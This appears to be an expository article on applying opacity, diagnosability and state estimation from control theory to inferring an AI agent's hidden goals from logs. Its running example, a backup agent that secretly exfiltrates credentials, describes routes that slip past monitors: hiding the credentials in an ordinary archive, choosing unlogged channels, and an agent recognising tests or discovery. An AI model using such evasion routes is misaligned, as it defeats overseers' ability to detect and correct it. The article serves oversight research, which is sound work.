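# Opacity, diagnosability and legibility as tests of whether an AI agent's goals can be inferred

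## Inferring a goal from partial observation: the basic model

Discrete-event systems theory is a branch of control theory that studies systems that have separate states and move between them only when an event occurs. Much of it concerns how much an outside party can infer about a system's unseen behaviour from its design and the behaviour they can see. The same problem arises with AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as a file system or a mail server. An overseer, either a person or another program, reads a log of some of the agent's actions and tries to infer the agent's goal.

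An observer can determine an agent's goal from a log of its behaviour when every account of that behaviour that fits the log involves the same goal. If even one far-fetched account with a different goal also fits, the goal remains undetermined. This condition has little content until someone specifies what the agent could have done and which of its actions leave a trace. Discrete-event systems theory has a standard way to specify both.

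### States, events and the observation map

The usual model is a finite automaton, which Yin (2019) writes as G = (X, Σ, δ, X₀) in *Estimation and Verification of Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems*. X is a finite set of states, Σ is a finite set of events, and X₀ is the set of possible starting states. The transition function δ gives the set of states δ(x, σ) that the system can enter when event σ occurs in state x. If δ(x, σ) is undefined, σ cannot occur in x. A run is any sequence of events that the automaton can produce from a starting state.

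Some events are observable and others are not. The observation map, P, turns a run into what the overseer sees of it. Yin's tutorial uses the simplest such map, the natural projection, which erases the unobservable events and keeps the observable ones in order. Two runs that differ only in their unobservable events therefore produce the same log, and the overseer cannot tell them apart at that point. *Opacity in Discrete Event Systems* (Yin, 2026) allows far more general maps. An event's visibility may depend on earlier events, a later event may change how the observer reads an earlier one, and entries may arrive late or out of order.

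### A backup agent with two possible goals

Consider an agent that backs up a company's files. The overseer knows that it has one of two goals but not which. With the authorised goal, it reads files, compresses them, sends the archive to the company's server and starts again. With the hidden goal, it does the same, except that on the first round it also takes a set of login credentials and sends them to an outside address along with the archive. From the second round on, it behaves as it would with the authorised goal.

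```
authorised:  a0 -read-> a1 -compress-> a2 -send-> a3 -read-> a1 ...

hidden:      b0 -read-> b1 -take credentials-> b2 -compress-> b3 -send outside-> b4
             b4 -read-> b5 -compress-> b6 -send-> b7 -read-> b5 ...
```

The log records "read", "compress", "send" and "send outside", but not "take credentials", the one unobservable event. In control theory, a "secret" is the set of states or runs that an observer is trying to detect. The secret state here is b4, which the agent enters when the credentials leave the company. An overseer who first opened the log after that would find only ordinary backups.

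Koohestani, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?*, give conditions under which an automaton correctly describes an agent's visible behaviour. The software around the model must restrict it to finitely many kinds of input and action, and everything the agent carries over from one step to the next must fit into a fixed, finite set of control states. Then some finite automaton generates exactly the sequences of inputs and actions that the agent can produce. The language model may still choose at random among the permitted moves, because the automaton records which sequences are possible, not how often they occur. The result fails if the agent has a memory that it can write to and read back without limit.

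By that standard, the backup agent is a defensible simplification, though it needs some care. It treats reading any of thousands of differently named files as the single event "read", the kind of abstraction Koohestani and colleagues assume for tool arguments. But if the agent could consult its own old archives when deciding what to do next, its memory would grow, and the diagram above would only approximate it.

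### Updating the state estimate

The state estimate is the set of all states the system could be in, given the model and the log so far. The overseer can update it after each log entry. Yin's rule applies the newly observed event to each state in the current estimate, discards the states in which that event cannot occur, and adds every state the system could then reach through unobservable events alone. In symbols, if q is the estimate and σ the new observation, the next estimate contains every x′ such that x′ ∈ δ(x, σw) for some state x in q and some (possibly empty) sequence w of unobservable events.

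Before the first entry, the estimate is {a0, b0}. The entry "read" moves a0 to a1 and b0 to b1. It also adds b2, because the agent may already have taken the credentials without the log showing it, so the estimate becomes {a1, b1, b2}. The entry "compress" moves a1 to a2 and b2 to b3. It rules out b1, since an agent in b1 has to take the credentials before it compresses anything, so the estimate becomes {a2, b3}. The overseer now knows that if the goal is the hidden one, the theft has already happened, but can't tell which goal the agent has until the next entry.

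| Log so far | Possible current states | Possible starting states |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | a0, b0 | a0, b0 |
| read | a1, b1, b2 | a0, b0 |
| read, compress | a2, b3 | a0, b0 |
| read, compress, send | a3 | a0 |
| read, compress, send outside | b4 | b0 |

A small change to the observation map can change these results even if the agent stays the same. Suppose the log leaves out destinations, so that both kinds of transfer appear as "send". The same three actions then produce the estimate {a3, b4}, and the overseer cannot tell a finished backup from a finished theft.

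Letting the observer see slightly more can help more than one would expect. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, works with an observer who counts every step, so an invisible event leaves an empty slot. In one of Bollig's examples, the observer can infer a fault from a single empty slot in an otherwise uniform sequence. The same convention would expose the backup agent's hidden goal before anything had left the company. The authorised agent always does something visible after "read", so an empty slot in second place would leave b2 as the only possibility. A log that recorded only that an action occurred, and not what it was, would be enough here.

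The estimate contains no probabilities, so a state stays in it as long as some run consistent with the log leads there, however rare that run is. Bollig similarly defines an observer as knowing a fact when it holds on all runs compatible with the observations. By this definition, the overseer who holds {a2, b3} does not know that the goal is the authorised one, even if they have excellent reasons for trusting the agent.

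An overseer can use the update rule in two ways, which require very different amounts of computation. To follow one agent as it works, the overseer needs only the current estimate and the latest log entry, and Yin notes that each update takes polynomial time. If the overseer wants to know beforehand what it could infer from any possible log, it has to build what Yin calls the observer, a second automaton whose states are the estimates. The observer's size can grow exponentially with the number of states in the original automaton. The backup agent's twelve states allow 4,095 non-empty estimates, but only ten can arise, because every estimate after the first transfer contains a single state. The reduction is often smaller in larger systems.

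### Three ways to encode a goal

None of these definitions includes goals, so applying them to an agent's intent requires deciding where in the automaton to represent the goal. There are at least three options.

The goal can be an initial state. The backup agent starts in a0 or b0, and knowing its goal means knowing which. Yin defines an initial-state estimate as the set of starting states from which the system could have produced the log. The last column of the table lists this estimate. Once the observer has identified the starting state, no later entry can undo the finding. To compute the estimate, one can label every state with the run's starting state and then update as before. The backup agent needs no added labels, because the letters a and b in its state names already show where it started.

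*Active Perception with Initial-State Uncertainty* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2024) is a precedent for this encoding on the observer's side. It studies an observer who cannot influence a system but can choose which sensor to query at each step, and who wants to end up with as little uncertainty as possible about the system's initial state. The paper uses a probabilistic model and names intent recognition as one of its applications.

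The goal can also be a current state, in which case the question is whether the agent is in a secret state now. If b4 is the secret state, the overseer is certain that the agent is in it immediately after "send outside". After one "read", the estimate is {b5} and the answer becomes no, although the overseer still knows that the agent was in b4. If all the b-states are secret instead, the question is whether the agent is currently pursuing the hidden goal. For the backup agent, this gives the same answers as asking where it started.

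The two encodings can give different results when an agent can change its goal in the middle of a run. An unobservable event from a1 to b1 can represent an instruction that an attacker has planted in a file and that the agent obeys on reading it. With this event added to the diagram, the current-state estimate after "read, compress, send outside" is still {b4}, so the overseer knows what the agent has just done. But the initial-state estimate goes back to {a0, b0}, so the overseer can't tell whether the agent began with the hidden goal or acquired it during the run. For anyone deciding whether to retrain the agent or clean up the files it reads, this is more useful to know than what the agent has just done.

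The overseer can also use later log entries to narrow down the agent's earlier state. In the base example, once "send outside" has appeared, the overseer can re-estimate the state just after the first "read". Yin calls this a delayed-state estimate and computes it by intersecting the estimate held at the time, {a1, b1, b2}, with the set of states from which the remaining entries could have followed. The result is {b1, b2}, so the overseer now knows that the agent had the hidden goal at that moment, but will never learn whether it had already taken the credentials.

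Finally, the goal can be a future visit to a state. *Secure Your Intention* (Yang and Yin, 2020) treats a system's intention as the fact that it will reach a secret state. Its motivating example is a robot that plans to attack a location and would rather take a longer route than let an outsider predict the attack. For the backup agent, the question is whether the overseer can be sure that b4 is coming before the agent reaches it. After "read, compress" the estimate is {a2, b3}. The next event from b3 leads to b4, but the agent never reaches b4 from a2, so the overseer cannot be sure. The next entry removes the uncertainty, but only after the credentials have gone.

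The choice of encoding can therefore determine whether a goal counts as inferable. From the same log, an overseer can always identify the initial state by the third entry but never gets advance warning of the theft. Yang and Yin connect the differences between encodings to three classical estimation problems: filtering, which estimates the present state; smoothing, which uses later data to improve an estimate of a past state; and prediction. Oversight presumably needs all three, since investigating an incident and deciding to halt an agent mid-task require different knowledge. Each encoding also assumes that a goal is a state of the system or a path through its states, which is open to doubt.

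### From hostile observer to overseer

*On the history of diagnosability and opacity in discrete event systems* (Lafortune, Lin and Hadjicostis, 2018) traces the study of fault diagnosis to the early 1990s, when Ford wanted to detect failing components in running cars and Johnson Controls wanted to do the same for heating and ventilation systems. The observer was an engineer, who had to infer faults such as a stuck valve from limited data because sensors were few and faulty parts were often hard to reach. The study of opacity began about ten years later in computer security, where the observer is an intruder and the designer wants to keep a secret from them. A system is opaque if every secret run looks the same to the observer as some non-secret run. Yin's 2026 overview calls diagnosability an "always eventually know" requirement and the strongest long-run form of opacity an "always not know"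 requirement.

Most of the work on hidden intentions belongs to the second tradition. Yang and Yin protect the robot's secret and treat the outsider who might foresee the attack as the threat. Recent research also aims to protect the secret. *Opacity Enforcing Supervisory Control with a Priori Unknown Supervisors* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows how to build a controller that keeps a system opaque even when an intruder eavesdrops on some of the controller's decisions. With an AI agent, we want to help the observer instead, because the secret is held by the agent or whoever has tampered with it. An overseer therefore has to fear the estimate {a3, b4}, which a security engineer would count as a success.

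The definitions can be reversed in this way with little difficulty, and some authors have already used them in both directions. In *Planning with Probabilistic Opacity and Transparency*, Udupa and Fu (2024) define transparency as the dual of opacity. A run is transparent when the secret is true of every run that looks the same to the observer, or of none of them. They recommend maximising opacity against an adversary and transparency where people and robots work together. In *On Prediction-Based Properties of Discrete-Event Systems*, Cui, Chen and colleagues (2025) use a single formalism for forecasting faults and protecting intentions, and one method to design controllers for either purpose.

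The assumptions behind these definitions suit oversight less well than the definitions themselves do. Opacity research normally assumes that the intruder knows the complete model of the system. This is prudent for a defender, because a secret hidden from a fully informed intruder is also hidden from a less informed one, but it is optimistic for an overseer, who would need a complete list of everything the agent might be doing. If the overseer's model lacks the b-states, the log "read, compress" gives the estimate {a2}, and the overseer is certain that the goal is the authorised one but may be wrong. The entry "send outside" would show that the model is incomplete, because no state in it permits that event, but a log that omits destinations would not contain that entry.

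Unlike an intruder outside a building, an overseer of software may be able to look inside. *Internal Target Information for AI Oversight*, a short post from the AI alignment community, considers an overseer who must detect an agent's target before the agent brings it about, and says that observing behaviour alone may not be enough. The post argues that an agent must use some information about its target to choose actions that lead there, much as a thermostat must contain its temperature setting, so this information exists inside the agent before the outcome occurs. The post does not use automata, but in an automaton model, readings of the agent's internals would be further observations, and a finer observation map can separate states that look the same in a log of actions. The post also says that this information will probably be extremely hard to find and interpret in a neural network.

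Very little published work applies the control-theory notions directly to the goals of AI agents. *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (Gu and Zhu, 2026) uses a similar method. It places a controller from discrete-event systems theory between a language model and its tools. The controller refuses any tool call whose preconditions, such as an unused approval, are not met, regardless of how the request is worded and without inferring the model's goals. Gu and Zhu state that this stops a credential leak if the leak requires an action that the workflow forbids at that point, but not if a permitted call carries the credentials in its arguments. For example, the controller would not stop a backup agent that put the stolen credentials in its ordinary archive.

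Yin's 2026 overview proposes applying opacity to language models, as the last item in a list of open research directions. The concern is user privacy. Prompts, conversation records and training data may contain sensitive material that a model's output could reveal, and Yin suggests that specifications modelled on opacity could provide a form of verifiable confidentiality. The proposal doesn't specify the system model, the attacker or the measure of secrecy. Because it uses opacity to protect the user's secret, an overseer who wants to expose a model's own goal would need to reverse the specification and require that opacity fail.

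## Opacity: goals an overseer can never be certain of

If the log leaves out where each archive goes, a backup agent that steals credentials on its first round and makes ordinary backups afterward produces the same entries as one that never steals anything. An overseer who reads this log may suspect the hidden goal but can never be certain of it, so control theorists would call the goal opaque. With a model of the agent, an overseer can find out whether a goal is opaque before the agent acts.

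Mazaré introduced opacity in cryptography in 2004 to analyse security protocols, as *Opacity of nondeterministic transition systems* (2018) notes. *Comparing the Notions of Opacity for Discrete-Event Systems* (Balun and Masopust, 2021) traces its later development. Bryans and co-authors defined opacity for Petri nets, which model processes that run side by side, and later for transition systems in general. Saboori and Hadjicostis adapted it to finite automata and added versions for secrets that an observer might uncover after the fact.

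All the versions share one condition, which Yin's 2026 overview writes in roughly this form:

```
for every secret run s, there is a non-secret run t with P(s) = P(t)
```

The run t provides cover for s, since the observer cannot tell which of them took place. An overseer wants the condition to fail, but a single secret run without cover is enough to make it fail, even if other secret runs are covered. Suppose the log records the destinations of web uploads but not of emails, and an agent with the hidden goal can send the credentials either way. The hidden goal is not opaque, because an upload would reveal it, but an agent that uses email stays hidden. An agent that chooses its own plan needs only one covered run to hide its goal, and control theorists call the existence of such a run weak opacity.

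A goal that the overseer rightly thinks 99% likely can still be opaque, which is why some researchers use probabilistic versions instead.

### Fixed goals, changing goals and late discoveries

Initial-state opacity suits a goal that the agent has from the start and keeps. It requires that for every run w from a secret starting state, some run w′ from a non-secret starting state has P(w′) = P(w). *Verification and Enforcement of State-Based Notions of Opacity in Discrete Event Systems* (Saboori, 2010) illustrates it with a generator of encryption keys. The generator's starting value, or seed, determines every key it will produce, so an eavesdropper who works out the seed can decrypt all the messages they have recorded. An overseer who identifies an agent's fixed goal can similarly reinterpret its earlier actions.

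Current-state opacity suits a goal that can change. It requires that, for every run that can end in a secret state, some run with the same log can end in a non-secret state. Equivalently, a state estimate must never contain only secret states.

The same agent can meet one of these requirements and fail another. If the log records destinations and the backup agent can also pick up the hidden goal from a planted instruction, the starting state b0 is initial-state opaque, but b4 isn't current-state opaque.

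K-step opacity extends current-state opacity to cover what the overseer may learn later. If a run consists of a first part s, which can end in a secret state, and a continuation t, which adds at most K log entries, there must be another run s′t′ with P(s′) = P(s) and P(t′) = P(t), in which s′ can end in a non-secret state from which t′ can continue. When K is zero, this is current-state opacity. Infinite-step opacity removes the limit on t, so no later entry may reveal the secret.

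Suppose that, in the earlier example of a log without destinations, the network provider charges for outside transfers. The charge appears as the next log entry, after the agent has left b4. If b4 is the only secret state, the agent is current-state opaque, because the overseer can never be certain that the agent is currently in b4. It isn't 1-step opaque, because the charge proves that the agent was in b4 one entry earlier. If the charge were the tenth entry after the transfer, the agent would be 9-step opaque but not 10-step opaque.

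Saboori recommends K-step opacity for secrets that stop mattering after a while, for instance because a transaction has gone through. K then corresponds to the overseer's deadline. If the company can cancel the stolen credentials only within the next ten entries, the overseer needs to find out within those ten entries. An investigator who wants to know months later what the agent was trying to do has no such deadline, and so needs to rule out infinite-step opacity.

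Opacity can be checked over infinitely many steps because a finite automaton eventually runs out of new situations. Saboori proved that for an automaton with n states, checking more than K = 2^(n²) − 1 steps never changes the result. Balun and Masopust report that Yin and Lafortune later lowered this bound to 2^n − 2. For the twelve-state backup agent, the bound falls from about 2 × 10^43 steps to 4,094.

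Even infinite-step opacity leaves a gap, because it is defined for each moment separately. In *High-order observers and high-order state-estimation-based properties of discrete-event systems*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2024) describe a system with two possible runs that produce the same single log entry. One run goes from an ordinary state to a secret state, and the other does the reverse. The observer then knows that the system has been in a secret state, but not whether this was before or after the entry, so the system passes the infinite-step test. Similarly, an overseer could be certain that an agent stole credentials in one of two sessions but never learn which. Zhang and colleagues discuss a stronger version of current-state opacity that closes this gap by requiring a cover run that avoids all secret states.

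All these versions concern the present or the past. Pre-opacity extends the idea to predictions that the system will reach a secret state.

### Checking the backup agent

The standard check for current-state opacity is to build the observer, the automaton of state estimates. The construction starts with the estimate before any log entry and applies the update rule for every entry that could come next. It repeats this for each new estimate until no more appear. The system is opaque if no estimate contains only secret states. If one does, an overseer who reads the log leading to it can be certain that the system is in a secret state.

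Here is the full list for the backup agent when both kinds of transfer appear in the log as "send":

| Log so far | State estimate |
|---|---|
| (empty) | a0, b0 |
| read | a1, b1, b2 |
| read, compress | a2, b3 |
| read, compress, send | a3, b4 |
| one full round, then read | a1, b5 |
| one full round, then read, compress | a2, b6 |
| two full rounds | a3, b7 |

The next "read" leads back to {a1, b5}, so the list is complete. Every estimate contains a state from the authorised half of the diagram, so the agent is current-state opaque even if all the b-states are secret. If the log had included destinations, the same search would have found {b4}, {b5}, {b6} and {b7}, any of which would prove that the agent has the hidden goal.

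The coarser log also satisfies the other three requirements. For any run with the hidden goal, there is an authorised run with the same entries that is in an a-state at every point. The overseer therefore cannot be certain that the agent had the hidden goal at the start, has it now or had it at any point in between. The hidden goal stays opaque for ever, however much more of the same log the overseer collects.

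Only a different log would help, such as one that left an empty slot for each invisible action.

This overseer can't clear an innocent agent either, since every authorised run looks like a run with the hidden goal. Bollig calls a secret two-sided opaque when the observer can establish neither that it has occurred nor that it hasn't. Ordinary opacity is one-sided and requires only that the observer can't establish that it has occurred. If authorised agents sometimes ran a visible "verify" step that agents with the hidden goal never ran, the hidden goal would still be opaque, but a "verify" entry would prove an agent innocent. This would help an overseer with many agents to check by shortening the list of suspects.

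The other versions need slightly different searches. For initial-state opacity, Yin's tutorial reverses every arrow in the automaton and reads the log backwards to find the possible starting states. For infinite-step opacity, it combines a forward search up to the moment in question with a backward search from the end of the log. Balun and Masopust show that any of the four versions can be converted into any other in polynomial time. Adding one state and a few transitions turns a current-state problem into an infinite-step one.

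### Why the check is expensive

Each extra state can double the number of estimates to check, so the time needed to check them all can grow exponentially. Opacity checking is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the size of the input, however long it takes. "Complete" means that opacity checking is in this class and that every other problem in the class can be converted into it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time check for opacity would therefore give polynomial-time solutions to all of them. Most researchers believe that this is impossible, though nobody has proved it.

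Bollig's lecture notes prove both halves of the result. Opacity lies in PSPACE because a program can keep a single estimate, which takes roughly one bit per state, instead of storing the whole list. The program repeatedly guesses the next log entry and updates the estimate. If some series of guesses leads to an estimate in which the secret is certain, the system isn't opaque. Savitch's theorem shows how to replace the guessing with a systematic search that still needs only polynomial memory.

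To show that no PSPACE problem is harder, Bollig starts from a known PSPACE-complete problem, deciding whether a nondeterministic automaton accepts every string. The proof turns the automaton into a system with two branches. On the private branch, the secret event occurs and any string can follow. On the public branch, the secret event does not occur and only strings that the automaton accepts can follow. The observer sees the string but not the choice of branch. The secret is therefore opaque exactly when the public branch can produce every string that the private one can, which happens exactly when the automaton accepts every string.

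Opacity is hard to check because checking it means comparing each secret run with all possible cover runs at once. Some related questions, including diagnosability, require comparing only two runs at a time, and Yin's tutorial solves them with an automaton whose states are pairs of the agent's states. The twelve-state backup agent has at most 144 such pairs, compared with 4,095 estimates. Opacity is easier to check when the log is very crude. Balun and Masopust show that if every visible action produces the same log entry, the problem drops to the complexity class coNP, and initial-state opacity can be checked in polynomial time.

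*Speed Me up if You Can* (Balun, Masopust and Osička, 2023) argued that no algorithm could check opacity much faster than the existing exponential ones. The argument relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long it takes to solve certain logic puzzles, and on a stronger version of it. AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, which also refutes the stronger version (Voss, 2026, *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*). The 2023 argument therefore rests on a false premise, but this doesn't by itself provide a faster check for opacity. The proof that checking opacity is PSPACE-complete never used the hypothesis, and Anthropic's algorithm beats brute force only on puzzles with more than 10^10000 variables.

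Opacity is harder still to check in systems made of several interacting parts. *Complexity of Detectability, Opacity and A-Diagnosability for Modular Discrete Event Systems* (2017) proves that the problem is EXPSPACE-complete, which means that even the memory required may grow exponentially. A team of ten agents with twelve states each can have 12^10, or about 62 billion, combined states. At one bit per state, a single estimate would take nearly eight gigabytes, and there are about two to the power of 62 billion possible estimates, far too many for an overseer to go through.

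These are worst cases, however. Yin's overview describes faster methods for modular systems whose secrets divide cleanly among the parts, or whose parts share few events. Empirical studies cited in *You Don't Know What I Know* (Cui, Yin and colleagues, 2022) found that observer automata are often much smaller than the worst case. The coarser log, for example, gives only seven estimates for the backup agent.

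### Why one log cannot establish opacity

An overseer can check some requirements, such as a ban on outside transfers, by looking at each run separately. Opacity can't be checked this way, because whether a run reveals the secret depends on what other runs were possible. Computer scientists call a requirement on a whole set of runs, such as opacity, a hyperproperty. Another is noninterference, a related security requirement that secret actions make no difference to what outsiders see. Logics such as HyperLTL can express such requirements because they can refer to several runs at once. According to Yin's overview, HyperLTL tools can check some versions of opacity efficiently.

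In the backup example, an authorised agent produces the entries "read, compress, send" whether or not the log can record an outside destination. An auditor who has only these entries can't tell whether the log would have shown a theft. Even a thousand such logs wouldn't be enough, because a thousand thefts would produce the same entries in a log that can't record outside destinations. The auditor also needs to know how the log works and what else the agent could have done.

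A second consequence is that removing runs can destroy opacity. An agent that satisfies an ordinary requirement, such as "no outside transfers", will still satisfy it after losing some of its options. But suppose the company makes authorised agents run a visible "verify" step before every transfer, while agents with the hidden goal carry on as before. An overseer who sees the log "read, compress, send" can now be certain that the agent has the hidden goal, because authorised agents no longer produce that log, even though the agent itself hasn't changed.

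A permission can also make oversight harder, even if every agent that uses it does so honestly. For example, if the company lets authorised agents use a second backup site outside its network, "send outside" no longer proves theft. An agent with a hidden goal could learn to run "verify" too, so the overseer has to model how such an agent might imitate an honest one.

### What the agent knows about the overseer

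Cui, Yin and colleagues define high-order opacity, in which the secret is what a user of the system knows, not something about the agent as in the earlier definitions. The user and an intruder both know the system's model but observe different events. The system is high-order opaque if the intruder can never be certain that the user knows some important fact. Formally, for every run s after which the user knows the fact, there must be a run t that looks the same to the intruder and after which the user does not know it.

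Their main example is a robot that moves between regions, only some of which have a signal. A control station sends it commands only when certain that the robot can receive them, and an eavesdropper wants to know when that is. Both can detect bridge crossings, but the station also detects red checkpoints and the eavesdropper blue ones. On the shortest route to a region with a signal, the robot crosses one bridge, so the eavesdropper knows that the station is about to transmit. On a longer route, the station detects a red checkpoint, a bridge crossing and then a red checkpoint, and is again certain. The eavesdropper detects only a blue checkpoint and then a bridge crossing, which also fits a different route that would have left the station unsure.

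Cui and colleagues check high-order opacity by tracking the pairs of states that the user might be unable to tell apart, which takes at most 2^(n²) states. The more obvious method, building the user's observer automaton and then an observer of that observer, can take as many as 2^(2^n). High-order opacity is PSPACE-complete, like ordinary opacity, and includes current-state opacity as the special case in which the user sees everything.

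The definition of high-order opacity fits an AI agent that knows it is being observed, although neither paper on the property is about overseeing AI agents. If the overseer is the user and the agent is the intruder, high-order opacity means that the agent can never be certain that the overseer has discovered its goal. An overseer may well want this, since an agent that knew it had been found out might try to destroy evidence or escape.

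The definition implies that an agent that can see every event the overseer sees can work out exactly what the overseer knows, because any two runs that look the same to the agent also look the same to the overseer. With the log that records destinations, a backup agent that understands the log knows it has been caught as soon as it sends the credentials. To keep a discovery from the agent, the overseer needs a source of information that the agent can't see.

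Suppose the overseer keeps the coarser log but adds a secret spot check, so that some outside transfers, though not all, set off an alert that only the overseer receives. After an alert, the overseer is certain of the hidden goal. The agent can't tell whether there has been an alert, because the same actions look identical to it either way, so the system is high-order opaque. This holds even if the agent knows that spot checks exist. However, as Cui and colleagues point out, the definition doesn't require the overseer ever to learn anything. A system whose overseer has no information would also satisfy it, so whether the alerts are frequent enough to be useful has to be checked separately.

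The roles can also be swapped, with the agent as the user and the overseer as the intruder. The important fact might then be that the agent is in a test rather than in real use. If the system is high-order opaque, the overseer can never be certain that the agent has recognised the test. Good behaviour would be hard to interpret, because the overseer couldn't tell whether the agent would have behaved the same way in real use. Zhang and colleagues extend the analysis to chains of any length, such as what the overseer knows about what the agent knows about the overseer's state estimate. They assume that each party knows which events the earlier parties in the chain can observe, so an agent second in the chain would have to know what its overseer logs.

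Both frameworks treat the parties as passive observers whose knowledge has no effect on the system. But an agent that knows about spot checks might behave differently. To represent this, the overseer would have to build the agent's beliefs into the states of the automaton, which could change the result considerably. If the possibility of an alert is enough to stop the agent from stealing the credentials, no alert will ever occur, and the overseer will not learn that the agent had the hidden goal.

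## Diagnosability: hidden acts that must come to light

If a theft of credentials isn't opaque, at least one way of committing it would be detectable from the log. An overseer would rather have a guarantee that every theft will be detectable from the log soon after it happens, which control theorists call diagnosability.

Sampath and co-authors gave the standard definition in 1995. Their first example, as Lafortune and colleagues recall, was a building's heating system, including its valve, pump and controller. The definition treats a fault as an unobservable event. For a single kind of fault, it amounts to this:

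```
there is a number n such that,
for every run s that ends in the fault
and every continuation t of at least n events,
every run w with P(w) = P(st) contains the fault
```

However the system continues, within n events the log fits only runs in which the fault has occurred.

Suppose the backup agent's fault is "take credentials" and the log records destinations. The next two events after the theft are always "compress" and "send outside". Only "send outside" rules out an authorised run, so the theft is diagnosable with a delay of two events. The overseer therefore becomes certain of the theft only as the credentials leave the company. Diagnosability limits how long the overseer stays in doubt, but it doesn't guarantee certainty soon enough to prevent harm. An overseer who needs certainty before the fault occurs needs a different property, fault predictability.

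### Why the delay needs a limit

A fixed limit also lets the overseer clear an honest agent. Bollig proves that, for a single observer, being able to detect every fault within D steps is equivalent to being able to confirm, whenever no fault has occurred, that there was none up to D steps earlier. If every theft must show up in the log within two events, the overseer can use a clean log to rule out all but the most recent thefts.

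Without a limit, the overseer loses this reassurance. Suppose the hidden agent can hold the credentials for any number of ordinary rounds but is certain to send them outside eventually. Every theft then comes to light, but no fixed number of rounds is enough to reveal them all. However long an honest agent's record is, it could also belong to a thief who is still waiting. Bollig calls eventual detection without a limit "unbounded diagnosability" and shows that this weaker property differs from standard diagnosability only if the model can require something to happen eventually. An ordinary finite automaton can't do this. If it allows the agent to wait any number of rounds, it also allows the agent to wait for ever, and the theft isn't diagnosable at all.

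The definition measures delay in events, not time, so a delay of two events could last a month. An agent that takes the credentials and then does nothing never reaches the second event. Yin's tutorial excludes such cases by assuming that the system can always continue and never runs forever without a visible event. These assumptions are reasonable for a heating system in constant use, but an overseer of an AI agent would have to justify them or set up an alert for when the agent stops producing visible events.

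### Two ways to test for diagnosability

The original test builds a diagnoser, which is the observer automaton with a label on every state to record whether a fault has occurred on the way there. The backup agent needs no labels, because b2 to b7 all come after the theft and the other states don't. After each log entry, the diagnoser gives one of three results: a fault has certainly occurred, it has certainly not occurred, or either is possible. After "read, compress", the estimate is {a2, b3}, so either is possible.

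A system can be diagnosable even if the verdict keeps returning to "open". For example, a patient version of the hidden agent can run any number of ordinary rounds before it steals anything, but it always sends the credentials outside in the same round in which it takes them. The overseer is in doubt during every round, because the agent might have just taken the credentials, but every "send" settles the doubt, so no theft stays hidden for more than two events. Diagnosability fails only if the doubt about a single theft can last forever. In the diagnoser, this appears as an indeterminate cycle, a loop of open verdicts that both a run with the fault and a run without it can follow indefinitely.

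The diagnoser can be exponentially large, like any observer automaton. In the early 2000s, two research groups independently found a way to avoid building it, according to Lafortune and colleagues. Their method, often called the twin plant, runs two copies of the system side by side. The copies must make every visible move together, but either can make an invisible move alone, so their logs always match. The test looks for a loop in which one copy has had the fault and the other hasn't. If there is no such loop, there is a limit on the delay in detecting the fault, because there are only finitely many pairs of states and two runs that look alike for long enough must repeat a pair.

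Of the backup agent's 144 possible pairs, only 22 can arise. The path that matters is short:

```
(a0, b0) -> (a1, b1) -> (a1, b2) -> (a2, b3) -> no shared move
```

At the last pair, the authorised copy can only "send" and the hidden copy can only "send outside". The theft occurs on entering (a1, b2). After that, the two copies can share only one more event, which confirms the delay of two.

An agent with 1,000 states has at most a million pairs of states but about 10^301 possible state estimates. Checking diagnosability with the twin plant therefore takes polynomial time, whereas checking opacity is PSPACE-complete.

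### When the log reveals only some thefts

Now suppose that on its first round the hidden agent can send the credentials either to the outside address, as before, or to the ordinary archive on the company's server, where an accomplice can collect them. This adds one arrow to the diagram, from b3 to b7, labelled "send".

The theft still isn't opaque, because an agent that chooses "send outside" produces a log that no authorised agent could produce. But it is no longer diagnosable. From (a2, b3) both copies can now "send" and reach (a3, b7). They can then loop through (a1, b5) and (a2, b6) back to (a3, b7) for ever, so the log never exposes an agent that uses the ordinary archive.

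The difference lies in the quantifiers. In the table, s stands for any run with a theft and t for any run without one.

| Property | Quantifiers | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque | for all s, some t | Every theft looks like some innocent run. |
| Not opaque | some s, for all t | At least one theft looks like no innocent run. |
| Diagnosable | some n, for all s, for all t | Once n events have passed since a theft, it looks like no innocent run. |
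| Not diagnosable | for all n, some s, some t | However long the overseer waits, some theft still looks like an innocent run. |

A system that is not opaque reveals at least one hidden run, but an overseer needs it to reveal every one. Lafortune and colleagues explain the relation using weak opacity, which holds if an observer cannot tell at least one secret run from a non-secret run. Lin showed in 2011 that a system is diagnosable exactly when it is not weakly opaque, counting only runs that have continued for long enough after the fault. Lafortune and colleagues therefore describe opacity as a strong form of non-diagnosability. Systems like this version of the backup agent are neither opaque nor diagnosable. They reveal some hidden runs but not all, so they don't give security engineers enough secrecy or overseers enough evidence.

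If a monitor catches an agent stealing credentials in a trial, that one run shows that the theft isn't opaque. A hundred more detections of the same kind would add nothing to the logical case for diagnosability, which depends on the runs that the trial didn't produce. An engineer might tolerate a rare undetectable fault in a pump, because the pump doesn't choose how it fails. But an agent that understands the log can choose an undetectable route, such as the ordinary archive, every time.

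### Overseers with different views

A company may have several monitors, each with access to different records. The simplest arrangement is to raise an alarm as soon as any one of them is certain of a fault. Bollig's notes define codiagnosability as the requirement that, after every fault, at least one monitor becomes certain within a fixed number of steps.

With several observers, catching thieves and clearing honest agents are no longer equivalent. In one of Bollig's examples, every fault sends a signal to exactly one of two observers, so one of them always detects it. When no fault has occurred, neither observer can confirm this alone, because a signal it didn't receive might have gone to the other.

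Sometimes observers can detect a fault together that none of them could detect alone. Takai and Yamamoto (2026), in *Intersection-based architectures for decentralized diagnosis of discrete event systems*, describe a plant where a job must not leave after only the first of three operations. Both observers see the first operation, but only one sees the second and only the other sees the third. If the job skips both later operations, neither observer can rule out that the one it doesn't see took place. Each sends a coordinator a list of the states the plant could be in, and only the faulty state is on both lists. The same could happen with a rule that every archive must pass either a malware scan or a human review, if the security team sees only the scans and the managers see only the reviews.

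The coordinator in this example has to compare the estimates before the job leaves the plant. After that, both estimates contain the same two possibilities, a job finished properly and a job finished after a fault, so comparing them no longer helps. The two logs together still contain the evidence, since neither shows an additional operation. A company that pools only its monitors' current conclusions may therefore miss evidence that it would have found in their logs.

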